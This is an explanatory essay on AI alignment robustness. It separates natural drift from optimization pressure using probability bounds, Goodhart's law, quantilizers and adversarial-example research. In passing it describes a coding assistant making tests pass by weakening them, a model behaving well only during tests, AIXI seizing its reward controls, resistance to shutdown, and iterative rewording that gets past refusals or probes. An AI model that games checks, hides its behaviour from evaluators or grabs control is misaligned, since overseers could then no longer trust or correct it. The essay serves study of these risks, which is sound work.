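# Robustness to Natural Drift and Robustness to Optimization Pressure in AI Alignment Claims

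## What separates natural drift from optimization pressure?

In AI safety, a system is robust if it keeps some desirable property when conditions change. Under natural drift, conditions change for reasons unrelated to the system's weaknesses, such as new users arriving or a company using the system for a new task. Under optimization pressure, they change because someone or something is searching for those weaknesses. A system may handle drift well and optimization pressure badly, so a claim that it is robust means little unless we know which of the two its makers have tested.

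Suppose developers have trained a language model to refuse harmful requests. A tester writes one harmful request in fifty ordinary phrasings, some curt, some polite, some misspelled, and the model refuses them all. Another person sends the same request and rewrites it after each refusal, keeping whatever seemed to bring the model closer to agreeing. On the fortieth attempt, the model complies. These results are compatible because the tester chose every phrasing before seeing any of the model's answers, while the second person used thirty-nine earlier answers to arrive at the wording that worked.

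Stating the difference exactly requires several terms. A *distribution* specifies how often each possible case occurs, such as how often users send each possible message. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the distribution on which developers built or tested a system and the one it encounters later. The *failure set* contains all the cases in which the property in question does not hold. If the property is refusing the tester's request, the failure set contains every phrasing that gets the model to comply. A *refusal* is a reply that declines the task, and *safety training* is training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, which includes refusing harmful requests. An *evaluation* is an organized test of what a model can do or tends to do. Developers also look inside models with a *probe*, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations (the numbers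 it computes on the way to an answer) to detect a property such as deception. Evaluations and probes can't measure safety directly, so they provide a *proxy*, a measurable score that stands in for what people really want.

*Natural drift* is a change in inputs, setting or weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model behaves) whose cause does not depend on where the system fails. *Optimization pressure* is the selection of inputs, outputs, weights or whole systems for a high score on some objective, where high scores can go together with failure. Most examples can be sorted by whether the choice of cases depends on how the system responds or on a score that goes together with its failures. If it depends on neither, the change is drift. Otherwise, a *search* is under way. A search is any process that applies optimization pressure, whether a person, a program, a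 training algorithm or the model itself runs it.

Let F be the failure set and Q the new distribution, so that Q(F) is the probability that a new case is a failure. A system is robust to drift if Q(F) stays small for distributions that arise without reference to F. It is robust to optimization pressure if Q(F) stays small even when a search has shaped Q, up to some *search budget* of tries, computation, time or money. The tester's fifty refusals are evidence about Q(F) for ordinary phrasings, but even there they are consistent with a failure rate of almost 6%, the upper 95% confidence limit after no failures in fifty random draws. They give hardly any information about what forty guided attempts might find.

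Drift and optimization pressure are defined by their causes, not by how much damage they do, and drift can be ruinous. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's Gemini models, notes that probes struggle with very long inputs and conversations of many turns, which can occur without anyone trying to fool a probe. Drift can also go unmeasured. Some changes between settings don't appear in the text a language model receives, and *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that evaluations that ignore them can be too optimistic.

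Current usage often runs the two notions together. The Gemini paper counts adversarial examples, inputs that somebody has crafted to cause an error, among the distribution shifts that models meet in production. Formally that is correct, since an attacker's messages do have a distribution and it does differ from the ordinary one. But the label leaves out the fact that matters most, which is that the attacker's distribution depends on F. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) does keep two quantities apart. For a model f and a family 𝔄 of admissible attacks it defines

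AdvRobustness(f) = 1 − sup Risk(a, f), with the supremum over all a in 𝔄,

so that the single worst attack fixes the score. A separate stability measure records how little the model's outputs change when its input changes slightly. This comes close to the distinction between pressure and drift without matching it: natural drift need not be slight, and a supremum grants the attacker an unlimited budget within whatever family the evaluator thought to write down.

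### Four searchers

The most familiar searcher is an outside attacker, who searches over inputs such as wordings, documents for the model to read, and whole conversations. If the developer has published the weights, the attacker can search over those too. The feedback may be only whether the model refused or complied, or it may include every internal activation if the weights are published. Money, patience, the provider's usage caps, and its willingness to close accounts all limit the attacker's search budget.

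*Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) describes a bank fraud with the same structure. A large British bank wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, but nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A thief with a card-writing machine put someone else's account number on his own card and withdrew that person's money with his own PIN. Decades of scratches and wear would almost certainly not have turned a card for one account into a working card for another, but a thief could easily make that change deliberately.

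Training is also a search, though it doesn't require anyone to intend harm. It searches over weights, using a loss or reward that the training program computes from the model's outputs as feedback. Its budget is the computation the developer will pay for, often with a penalty for straying far from the starting model. In much safety training, the reward comes from a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer, so the reward is a proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates a possible result with a thought experiment. Suppose long answers tend to be better only because informative answers are both longer and better. The reward model may then treat length as a sign of quality, and selecting for its score will produce longer answers that are no better.

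Developers search whenever they choose among models or methods. They use evaluation results to compare training recipes, saved versions of a model, or monitoring schemes, and the release date usually limits how much they can search. Suppose a team trains twenty versions and ships the one with the fewest failures on a fixed test. Part of that version's lead will be real, but the rest may arise because its failures happen to be ones the test doesn't cover. This can happen even when everyone behaves honestly.

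Campbell (2011), a reprint of psychologist Donald Campbell's 1976 paper on program evaluation, describes an experiment in Texarkana in which schools paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to specific items on the final test. They defended this by pointing out that everyone had agreed the goal was a higher score on that test.

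The optimizer can also be the model itself, a case that Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) named "mesa-optimization" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Such a model searches over its own outputs and plans. Its feedback comes from its own predictions and, when it acts through tools, from what happens after each step. Its budget is the computation and number of steps it gets before something halts it. If it can also tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*, its search includes the option of behaving well only during tests.

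Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an undated online encyclopedia article, illustrates the extreme case with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an agent that maximizes a reward signal. Hutter imagined programmers training the agent by controlling that signal. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing the controls, which is consistent with its design because it is built only to maximize reward. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) describes a milder form, in which a system respects a constraint at first but finds the "nearest unblocked strategy" around it once it has more optimization power. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, a 2019 essay, concludes that AI differs here from the rest of engineering because the product may itself supply the pressure it has to withstand. Researchers disagree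 about whether a well-aligned system would ever supply such pressure.

### Cases that mix the two

A popular chatbot may have millions of users, many of whom rephrase a request when the first wording fails, and none of them need be an attacker. Variation in wording that arises because people differ is drift, but rewording after a refusal is search, since the next input depends on the last response. Each user makes only a few attempts, but if a refusal fails for one wording in a hundred, a user who tries ten independent wordings gets through about one time in ten. The larger change comes when users post what worked. Newcomers then start from other people's successes, and the attempts of many casual users become one large search that builds on earlier results. The closest concept in the literature is probably what Manheim calls accidental steering, in which several agents, not necessarily malicious,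 together push a system into a failure that at least one of them did not anticipate.

Whether fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for a particular job, counts as optimization pressure depends on the property in question. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on billing records, which optimizes the weights for accurate billing. If a good billing score has no connection with failing to refuse harmful requests, the change in weights is drift with respect to refusals, and any harm to them is a side effect. But if the training examples reward the model for always giving the customer an answer, the same procedure selects partly against refusing. Optimization pressure is therefore always pressure on a particular property, and its strength depends on how closely the score is correlated with the failure. That correlation is often unknown in advance, so a customer with harmless data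 and aims may be applying pressure without any way of noticing it.

A fixed library of old attacks has features of both drift and optimization pressure. Attackers found these inputs by searching against earlier models, and an evaluator now runs them against a new one. This is a *static test*, one whose items were fixed before anyone saw the system under test. In an *adaptive test*, the next item depends on how the system answered earlier ones. The library resembles drift because nothing in it responds to the new model. Yet each item was included because it worked against an older model, and if the two models share training data and methods, they probably share some failures, so the library retains some of the original pressure. This pressure weakens as the models become less similar. The effect can even reverse, because developers who include the library in safety training may make its items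 the least likely attacks to succeed.

Failing such a test is therefore strong evidence of a fault, but passing it is only weak evidence that new searches will find none. Anderson and Needham write that one can always check that a cryptographic protocol avoids "the old familiar sins", but that now and then someone finds a new kind of flaw. Their example is a key-exchange protocol that Needham himself had published with Michael Schroeder. Seventeen years passed before Gavin Lowe noticed that an impostor could sit between the two parties and pass as one of them.

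### Goodhart, Campbell and the four variants

The idea began in economics and social science. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Campbell proposed a similar law for social indicators, possibly before Goodhart, which holds that the more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to track.

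Campbell's best illustration compares vote counts with census figures in Chicago. The vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had almost none, yet people in the region trusted the census and suspected the votes. Campbell thought they were right. Votes brought jobs, money and power, so people had tried to manipulate the count for as long as anyone could remember, whereas until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions. A poorly protected measure can therefore stay accurate for years if no one has a reason to distort it. Campbell conceded that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

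Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sorted such failures into four kinds, following Scott Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy*. In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy M is the true goal G plus noise, so selecting for a high M also selects for a lot of noise. If G and the noise follow independent bell curves centered on zero with equal spread, the expected value of G is half the measured M. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, and calls regressional Goodhart the easiest variant to beat, since a good Bayesian discounts the score. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that it cannot be avoided. Both are right, because discounting the score corrects one's expectations but doesn't get the better player selected when the height rule has passed them over.

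*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection moves the system into a region where the old relation between M and G no longer holds. For example, wind speed varies with height differently above the top of the atmospheric boundary layer than below it, and no number of readings from below will reveal the change. In *causal* Goodhart, acting on the measure breaks the relation between M and G. For example, a builder might use a sound model of the wind to decide where to put windmills, then build so many that they change the wind.

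*Adversarial* Goodhart involves a second agent with different goals, who knows which proxy will decide the outcome. In the simplest model, the regulator selects on M_R = G_R + X, where G_R is the regulator's goal and X is noise, and the agent responds by selecting on M_A = G_A · X, where G_A is the agent's goal. If X averages zero and is independent of G_A, then M_A is uncorrelated with G_A across all cases. But X tends to be positive among the cases that pass the regulator's filter, so M_A is correlated with G_A there. A survey of the full set beforehand would not have revealed this correlation.

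*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional effect does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is historically fair, since Goodhart had policy in mind, not measurement noise. But it matters less for the contrast with drift, because all four Goodhart variants need someone or something to select or act on a proxy, even though only the adversarial one needs an opponent.

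### From computer security to AI

Computer security engineers came to the distinction through practice. Anderson and Needham compared ordinary programming, where things go wrong by accident, to programming "Murphy's computer". They compared designing protocols for a hostile network to programming Satan's computer, which gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment. In his foreword to *Security Engineering* (2001), Schneier distinguished a reliable program, which works despite random faults, from a secure one, which works despite an intelligent adversary who keeps trying to make it fail.

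Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, applied this to AI in a fictional dialogue, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). In its example, a program that takes in one kilobyte at a time has about 10^2400 possible inputs, of which, say, 10^100 make it misbehave. Trying a billion inputs a second, chosen without regard to misbehavior, would not hit a bad one before the end of the universe, but an adversary who understands the program may find one. So far this is Schneier's point. But when the other speaker attributes the difficulty to the adversary's intelligence, Yudkowsky's security expert corrects her: "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." A sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, already describes systems "subject to potentially adverse optimization pressures"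 that need a "robustness property".

The dialogue also distinguishes ordinary paranoia from the security mindset. A defender with ordinary paranoia imagines attacks and blocks them one by one, for instance by hiding the password file more carefully. A defender with the security mindset looks for the assumption the whole defense depends on and tries to do without it, for instance by storing only a scrambled form from which nobody can recover the passwords. Like the fixed library, even a long list of blocked attacks covers only what its compilers imagined.

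Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* (2018) gives an example with no adversary. A single number drawn at random from a standard bell curve exceeds 4 about three times in 100,000, but the largest of a million draws almost always does. Garrabrant states that the claim covers any optimization, so it applies to training and model selection as well as to the thief with the card-writing machine.

Arbital adds that success is also harder to recognize, because a security engineer's design must defeat every attack an opponent can think of, while a bridge-builder needs to find only one design that stands. The failure of all attacks so far is only probabilistic evidence that the next one will fail. The article also says the analogy with security is limited, because if everything goes right, the AI is not an adversary, and part of the work is to build an AI that never becomes one.

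### Losing competence and losing the goal

This distinction is easy to confuse with another well-known division of robustness. *2-D Robustness*, a note that grew out of the work on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, distinguishes two ways a system can fail in a new situation. It may lose its competence and break, or it may stay competent but pursue something other than what its makers intended. The note describes the second failure as more dangerous in general, since a capable system with the wrong objective might, for example, resist shutdown. More robustness is therefore not always better, because a system that gets thoroughly confused may be preferable to one that skillfully does the wrong thing.

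That distinction concerns what fails, while drift and pressure concern how the failing case arose. Each kind of failure can result from either drift or pressure, as the example of a hypothetical coding assistant illustrates.

| | Competence lost | Competence kept, goal lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Natural drift** | The assistant meets an unfamiliar programming language and writes code that does not run. | In a new company's code base it makes the tests pass by weakening the tests. |
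| **Optimization pressure** | An attacker finds an input that reduces its output to gibberish. | An attacker finds an input that sets it to work, ably, for the attacker. |

According to the note, its two axes have no obvious measure, and the discussion beneath it shows the difficulty. One reader gave an image classifier's mistake as an example of a pure failure of competence. Another asked why it was not a failure of the objective, if the objective was to classify pandas accurately. The cause of such a mistake is easier to establish, because one can usually find out whether somebody altered the picture until the classifier got it wrong.

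## Why can a rare failure become a common one under search?

Suppose a model fails in one ordinary conversation out of 10,000. A company that releases the model to a new group of customers may never notice the failure, but someone who searches for it patiently may learn to produce it at will. Elementary probability and the *density ratio*, which is how many times more likely a case is under the new distribution than under the old one, explain most of this difference.

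### What a limited shift can do

Call the old distribution P and the new one Q, so that a case x has density ratio w(x) = Q(x)/P(x). Let p = P(F) be the old failure rate. To get the new failure rate, add up Q(x), which equals w(x)·P(x), over every case in the failure set F. If no case becomes more than M times likelier, then

Q(F) = Σ w(x)·P(x) ≤ M · Σ P(x) = M·p,

where both sums run over the cases in F. With p = 1/10,000 and M = 5, the new failure rate is at most 5 in 10,000, or 0.05%.

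Drift will seldom raise the failure rate even that far. Dividing the sum by p shows that Q(F)/p is the average density ratio among the failing cases. Among all cases the density ratio averages exactly 1, because probabilities still add up to 1 after the shift. A shift that affects failures no differently from other cases therefore leaves the failure rate near p. The rate reaches M·p only if every failing case becomes M times likelier, which would happen only by chance if the cause of the shift has nothing to do with F. Chance can raise the rate, for instance when new customers ask mostly about the one subject the model handles badly, but the bound still holds. A search, by contrast, raises the density ratio on failures because they are failures.

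The argument assumes that p is known, but low failure rates are hard to measure. Confirming with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 random cases with no failures, so some researchers try to forecast rare failures from smaller samples.

### Keeping the best of n

The easiest search to analyze is *best-of-n*, in which the searcher draws n cases independently from P, scores each one and keeps the highest. Developers use it to pick the best of several answers from a language model, and an attacker can use it to pick the worst. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) works out how far it moves the distribution. If v is the share of all cases that score below a given case, then v is uniform between 0 and 1 for a random case. All n draws fall below a given v with probability vⁿ, so the best draw has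 density n·vⁿ⁻¹. This is also its density ratio, which peaks at n when v = 1. Best-of-n therefore satisfies the bound with M = n.

The *KL divergence*, a common measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, is the average logarithm of the density ratio, taken over cases from the new distribution. For best-of-n the averaging gives

KL = ln n − (n−1)/n.

Earlier papers treated this formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound, because it doesn't account for the chance that the same output turns up more than once. For example, if a model can give only two answers, each half the time, best-of-n can at most make the better one certain. The KL divergence therefore never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, even though the formula's value grows without limit as n increases.

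Suppose a searcher gets 10,000 independent tries at the failure with p = 1/10,000 and can recognize a failure on sight. The bound M·p is 100%, so it doesn't rule anything out. The exact chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The KL divergence is at most 8.2, and about 5.2 if the score only separates failures from everything else, because most of the draws then tie.

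| Starting from p = 1 in 10,000 | Density ratio at most | Failure rate | KL divergence at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 0.01% | 0 |
| Drift with M = 5 | 5 | at most 0.05% | 1.6 |
| Best of 100, failures recognized | 100 | 1.0% | 3.6 |
| Best of 10,000, failures recognized | 10,000 | 63% | 8.2 |
| Draw until a failure appears | 10,000 | 100% | 9.2 |

A static test of 10,000 random cases would also contain at least one failure 63% of the time. But under drift that failure remains one conversation among 10,000, whereas the searcher discards the other 9,999 and keeps it. If the model responds the same way each time, the searcher can reuse the failure without searching again.

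How much search raises the rate of a rare failure depends heavily on whether the searcher can recognize it. Suppose one case in 10,000 is a real failure, and the searcher's judge flags every failure but also flags 1% of harmless cases. Then only about one flagged case in a hundred is a real failure, and a searcher who picks among them at random succeeds about 1% of the time, however many cases they draw. Anyone can tell a refusal from a set of instructions, but a subtle error in expert advice is much harder to spot, and a searcher who isn't an expert may find thousands of candidates without knowing which ones are real.

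The last row of the table shows a procedure that Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat, which draws until a case reaches a threshold. It takes 1/p tries on average and has a KL divergence of exactly ln(1/p), which is only 13.8 for a failure with p = 1 in a million. Because KL divergence grows only logarithmically, it is a poor safety guarantee. A drift with M = 5 has a KL divergence of at most 1.6. But if one knows *only* that the KL divergence is at most 1.6, the failure rate could be as high as 23%, because an average can stay small while a few cases become thousands of times likelier and the rest hardly change. Penalizing KL divergence during training therefore rules out much less than a developer might expect from its small value.

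The KL divergence may not give any warning either. In one example from Beirami and colleagues, a model has five possible outputs, and the one with the highest score has probability 1 in 10,000. As n rises, the KL divergence soon levels off and climbs again only around n = 10,000, when best-of-n begins to find the rare output. Someone who stopped at n = 1,000 might well conclude that further search would change nothing.

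Density ratios also limit how far anyone can usefully optimize an imperfect reward model. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-n produces worse answers once n passes a threshold.

### Search with feedback

Independent tries are an inefficient way to search because none of them uses the results of the others. A four-digit combination lock has 10,000 settings, so each random guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening it. If a thief can feel a click whenever a wheel is in the right place, ten tries per wheel are enough, or forty in all. After those forty tries, the thief is 10,000 times more likely to have the right setting than after a single random guess. The rule that n tries raise the density ratio to at most n holds for best-of-n, but it fails when the searcher uses earlier results to choose later tries.

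Feedback helps a searcher more when partial success is visible. If a lock doesn't click, even a clever thief has thousands of settings to try. The user in the earlier example who got a model to comply on the fortieth wording could see that some refusals came closer to agreement than others. A searcher who has the model's weights can do better still by computing the *gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the score fastest. The number of tries such a searcher will need can't be predicted from p alone, since with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 the search could take forty steps or forty thousand.

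### When drift reaches something new

The bound M·p requires a finite M, and M is not always finite under drift. If a case had probability zero under the old distribution and has positive probability under the new one, its density ratio is infinite. For example, if a company tested its model only in English and then opens it to Finnish speakers, the old failure rate implies nothing about the Finnish conversations.

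Language models run into a milder version of this problem all the time. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) notes that a single limit on every density ratio is unlikely to hold for them, because their outputs have become so long. Simple arithmetic shows why. If a change makes each of a thousand words just 1% likelier given the words before it, the text as a whole becomes about 21,000 times likelier. The paper works instead with *coverage*, the share of the new distribution on which the density ratio is at least M. If this share is C, then splitting F into the cases below M and the cases at or above it gives

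Q(F) ≤ M·p + C.

If 2% of the new conversations are in Finnish and the rest satisfy M = 5, the failure rate could be as high as 2.05%. Nearly all of that upper limit comes from the Finnish conversations, which nobody has tested.

Such cases can look ordinary. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) tested an image classifier on pictures with heavy random noise and found that it was right 57% of the time. On the published version of the same test, whose makers had saved the noisy pictures as compressed files, accuracy fell to 10%. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions, and nobody had chosen the compression to fool the classifier. The bound keeps the failure rate low under drift only when the new cases are similar enough to the old ones for M to be small, and visual similarity is evidently a bad guide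 to that.

### Quantilizers

One could try to keep rare failures rare by building an agent that obeys a limit on the density ratio. Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed such an agent, called a *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A maximizer picks the action with the highest expected utility. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q.

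A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q of actions makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. This density-ratio bound applies to harm as well as to failures, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, even if the utility function leaves that harm out. The factor is 10 for a quantilizer that uses the top 10% of actions and 100 for one that uses the top 1%. If people would cause a disaster once in 10,000 decisions, the top-1% quantilizer causes one at most once in 100.

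Taylor also showed that quantilizers are optimal among agents with this guarantee. To meet it for *every* possible cost function, an agent can't give any action more than 1/q times its base probability, because that action might be the only costly one. The best such agent gives the highest-ranked actions as much probability as this limit allows, which makes it a quantilizer. Rewind-and-repeat in effect runs a quantilizer, because drawing actions from the base distribution until one lands in the top fraction q yields the same distribution. This takes 1/q draws on average.

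The essay *when to use quantilization* gives an intuition for why human behavior should be a good base. When people write down a goal, they may forget to list some failures, but they are unlikely to leave out the mistakes they often make themselves. A disastrous action that the stated goal doesn't list as a failure should therefore be rare among the things people do.

The guarantee limits how selective the agent can be. To keep disasters below 1% in the example above, q must be at least 1/100, so the agent can't be restricted to anything narrower than the best 1% of ordinary actions. If its operators want a plan that people would find once in a million tries, a quantilizer selective enough to find it reliably has a factor of a million, which raises the bound on disasters above 100%. MIRI acknowledges that the results also depend strongly on the choice of base distribution, and that quantilizers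 do badly in repeated games and where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Repetition is a problem because the factors multiply. If an agent makes ten separate decisions, each from the top 10%, the density ratio of the whole sequence can reach ten billion.

### How far away is the nearest error?

Probability gives the number of tries a blind search needs, but it doesn't explain why guided searches so often succeed in a few steps. For image classifiers, Ford and colleagues found a geometric explanation. They treat an image as a point in a space with one dimension for each number that describes the image. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color pictures, have 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, so their space has 3,072 dimensions. The failure set is every point the classifier mislabels, and the relevant adversarial examples are the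 points in that set that are very close to an image the classifier labels correctly.

Take a correctly classified image and add Gaussian noise to it, meaning that each of the 3,072 numbers changes by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. Now suppose that the boundary of the failure set is flat, like a wall at distance d from the image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the wall matters, and this part is itself a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A noisy copy is an error if that part exceeds d, so

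μ = Φ(−d/σ), and therefore d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below t.

For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, which puts the nearest error at distance 0.23. This distance doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, but the distance from the original to a typical noisy copy does, because it is σ times the square root of the number of dimensions. In three dimensions that is 0.17, so the nearest error is farther away than most noisy copies. In 3,072 dimensions it is 5.54, yet random noise of that size causes an error only one time in a hundred, because it is spread over thousands of directions and nearly all of them are irrelevant. A search that finds the right direction causes an error every time by moving only 0.23 from the original.

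The formula also shows that making failures rarer in random noise adds little protection against search. If the developers of this classifier cut its error rate in noise ten-thousandfold, from 1% to one in a million, the distance to the nearest error only about doubles, from 0.23 to 0.48.

Real networks don't have flat boundaries, and there are two ways to deal with this. The first is to use a theorem, the *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality*. For any failure set with an error rate μ below one half, the median distance from a *noisy* image to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), with equality when the boundary is flat. So for a given error rate, errors are farthest from the typical noisy image when the boundary is flat. The theorem doesn't cover the clean image at the center of the noise. In principle, all the errors could lie in a distant shell around the clean image, so that noisy copies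 often land on an error while the original has none nearby.

Ford and colleagues also measured the distance to the nearest error in several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used a gradient-guided search to find the error nearest to the clean image. Most of the distances were close to those given by the flat-boundary formula. They also searched outward from noisy images and found distances close to the theoretical maximum in all five networks they compared, so these networks were already about as robust as geometry allows given their error rates in noise.

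The agreement is statistical, and individual images can depart from it. One network labeled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. From that rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, but the search found one at 0.189. When the search could aim for any wrong label, it found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted for a poodle error.

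### What training changes

If the nearest errors are close to an input because noise still causes some errors, then training against either problem should help with the other. Ford and colleagues compared *noise training*, which adds random noise to the training images, with *adversarial training*, which adds inputs that a search has just found to fool the network. On average, both methods increased the noise level a network could tolerate and the distance to its nearest error. Noise training increased the noise level more, while adversarial training increased the distance more. The adversarially trained network departed furthest from the flat-boundary formula, in the favorable direction.

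Neither method came close to removing the errors. A network trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.15 correctly classified 99.9% of its training images with that noise, but only 77.5% of new ones.

The benefits also did not extend to every kind of drift. On a benchmark of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, an ordinary network averaged 76.3% accuracy, an adversarially trained one 80.9%, and one trained with mild noise 81.2%. But at the most severe loss of contrast, the ordinary network scored 85.7%, the adversarially trained one 55.3%, and the noise-trained one 19.4%. Fog produced a similar reversal. The geometric argument is about Gaussian noise, so it does not cover fog.

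One network did not fit this pattern. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, adversarial training produced a network that withstood small deliberate changes but did worse in random noise, with accuracy in one Gaussian test falling from 96.9% to 78.2%. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a violation of the flat-boundary assumption. Earlier work had found that the network seems to apply a threshold to each pixel, treating it as black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones. Someone who tested only small deliberate changes would have called this network the more robust one.

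They also tested several published ImageNet defenses that other researchers had already broken. These defenses had made gradients useless to the searcher without removing the errors. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a quick test with random noise would have exposed them before anyone built a better attack.

### The images a network accepts

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) ask how much of image space a network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat", rather than how close the errors are to one image. They sample such images by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network assigns "cat" more than 90% confidence. The results usually still look like noise to a person.

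They then estimate how many dimensions the samples spread over. Their main measure, the participation ratio, counts the directions in which the samples vary substantially. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network it gives about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. A second measure, based on distances between neighboring samples, gives at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. The gap is also very large in CLIP, a model that matches images to text. The set of images CLIP matches to a string of gibberish has more than 135,000 dimensions out of 150,528, about the same as the set for "a photo of a bedroom".

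Salvatore and colleagues argue that this is why adversarial examples exist. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every point, so a picture of a dog is never far from an image the network would classify as a cat. They illustrate this by modeling the set as a randomly placed ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from very low to the full 3,072, the expected squared distance to it from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50.

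They tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that a network still labels correctly when a set of strong attacks alters each pixel slightly. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets, and random points lay farther from those sets. ImageNet networks followed the same pattern. Even the most robust CIFAR-10 networks had sets with about 250 dimensions by the participation ratio, some 25 times the figure for photographs. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the classes with the lowest-dimensional sets, between 80 and 140 dimensions, yielded samples that a person could recognize as a horse, a dog or a deer.

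The correlation is clear, but it doesn't establish that high dimension causes the fragility. The two measurements are also not fully independent. The samples begin as random noise, which varies in all 3,072 dimensions. If the search has to move them only a little before the network is confident, they will still vary in nearly all of those dimensions, so a short distance almost guarantees a high measured dimension. The results are better read as a single well-supported finding that, in ordinary networks, a guided search starting almost anywhere soon reaches almost any class, and that robust training increases the distance it has to move.

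### From images to text

The probability argument applies unchanged to language models. It depends only on how likely each case is, so the density-ratio bound and the best-of-n arithmetic hold for messages as well as pictures. Beirami and colleagues note that their results help explain why best-of-n can break a model's safeguards when the score serves a harmful purpose.

The distance formula does not carry over to text, because text consists of separate words and Gaussian noise cannot be added to a word. Ford and colleagues also assume that the right answer stays the same after a small change, but deleting the word "not" can reverse what a reader should conclude. Changes to an image are kept small so that it still looks like the original to a person. Someone trying to get a harmful answer from a chatbot usually has no reason to stay close to any particular message, and so has more freedom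 than the image results allow for.

For text, McDiarmid's inequality would give a weaker result than the isoperimetric bound if the words in a string were independent of one another. In that case, if 1% of all 1,000-word strings were failures, at least half of all such strings would lie within 67 word changes of a failure. But words in real sentences depend strongly on their neighbors, and 67 changes are enough to turn one request into another, so this is at most a hint that failures in text may also lie near ordinary inputs.

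Salvatore and colleagues suggest that the argument about dimensions will extend to language, since for any given next word there are probably exponentially many gibberish strings that would make a model likely to produce it. They propose this as future work and did not measure it. The number of possible messages is certainly vast, but that doesn't establish how many of them are failures or whether a search would get any feedback that it was getting closer to one.

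The geometric argument applies best to a model's activations, because one can add noise to them and the distance between two sets of them has a plain meaning. A probe that compares a weighted sum of activations with a threshold has a flat boundary, so d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ) holds exactly under Gaussian noise. A probe that random noise in the activations almost never fools can therefore have an error a short distance away. An attacker who can only type messages may be unable to reach that point, because not every set of activations corresponds to something a person could write. Training that adjusts the weights doesn't have this restriction, since it can change which activations a given message produces.

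## Does one kind of robustness imply the other?

A system that fails on no input would be robust to both drift and optimization pressure. Real guarantees are narrower. A typical one for an image classifier is that no attack can change its label for a given photograph by altering each pixel less than some small amount. Next year's photographs will differ from this one by far more than that, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. Experiments are needed to find out whether robustness to attacks still helps with new photographs, and whether robustness to new photographs helps against attacks.

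### From attacks to new photographs

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 conditions. In the synthetic conditions, they altered existing pictures with noise, blur, simulated fog or gradient-guided attacks. Only the attacks involve a search. The natural conditions used unmodified images from new sources, such as ImageNetV2, a test set built by repeating the procedure used for the original.

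Raw accuracy can't settle the question, because better classifiers tend to do better on every test. Suppose one classifier falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on new images, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second scores higher on the new images but loses 14 points instead of 5. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve β to 78 ordinary classifiers, which predicts accuracy on the new test (acc₂) from accuracy on the standard one (acc₁). They define *effective robustness* as whatever a classifier achieves beyond that prediction:

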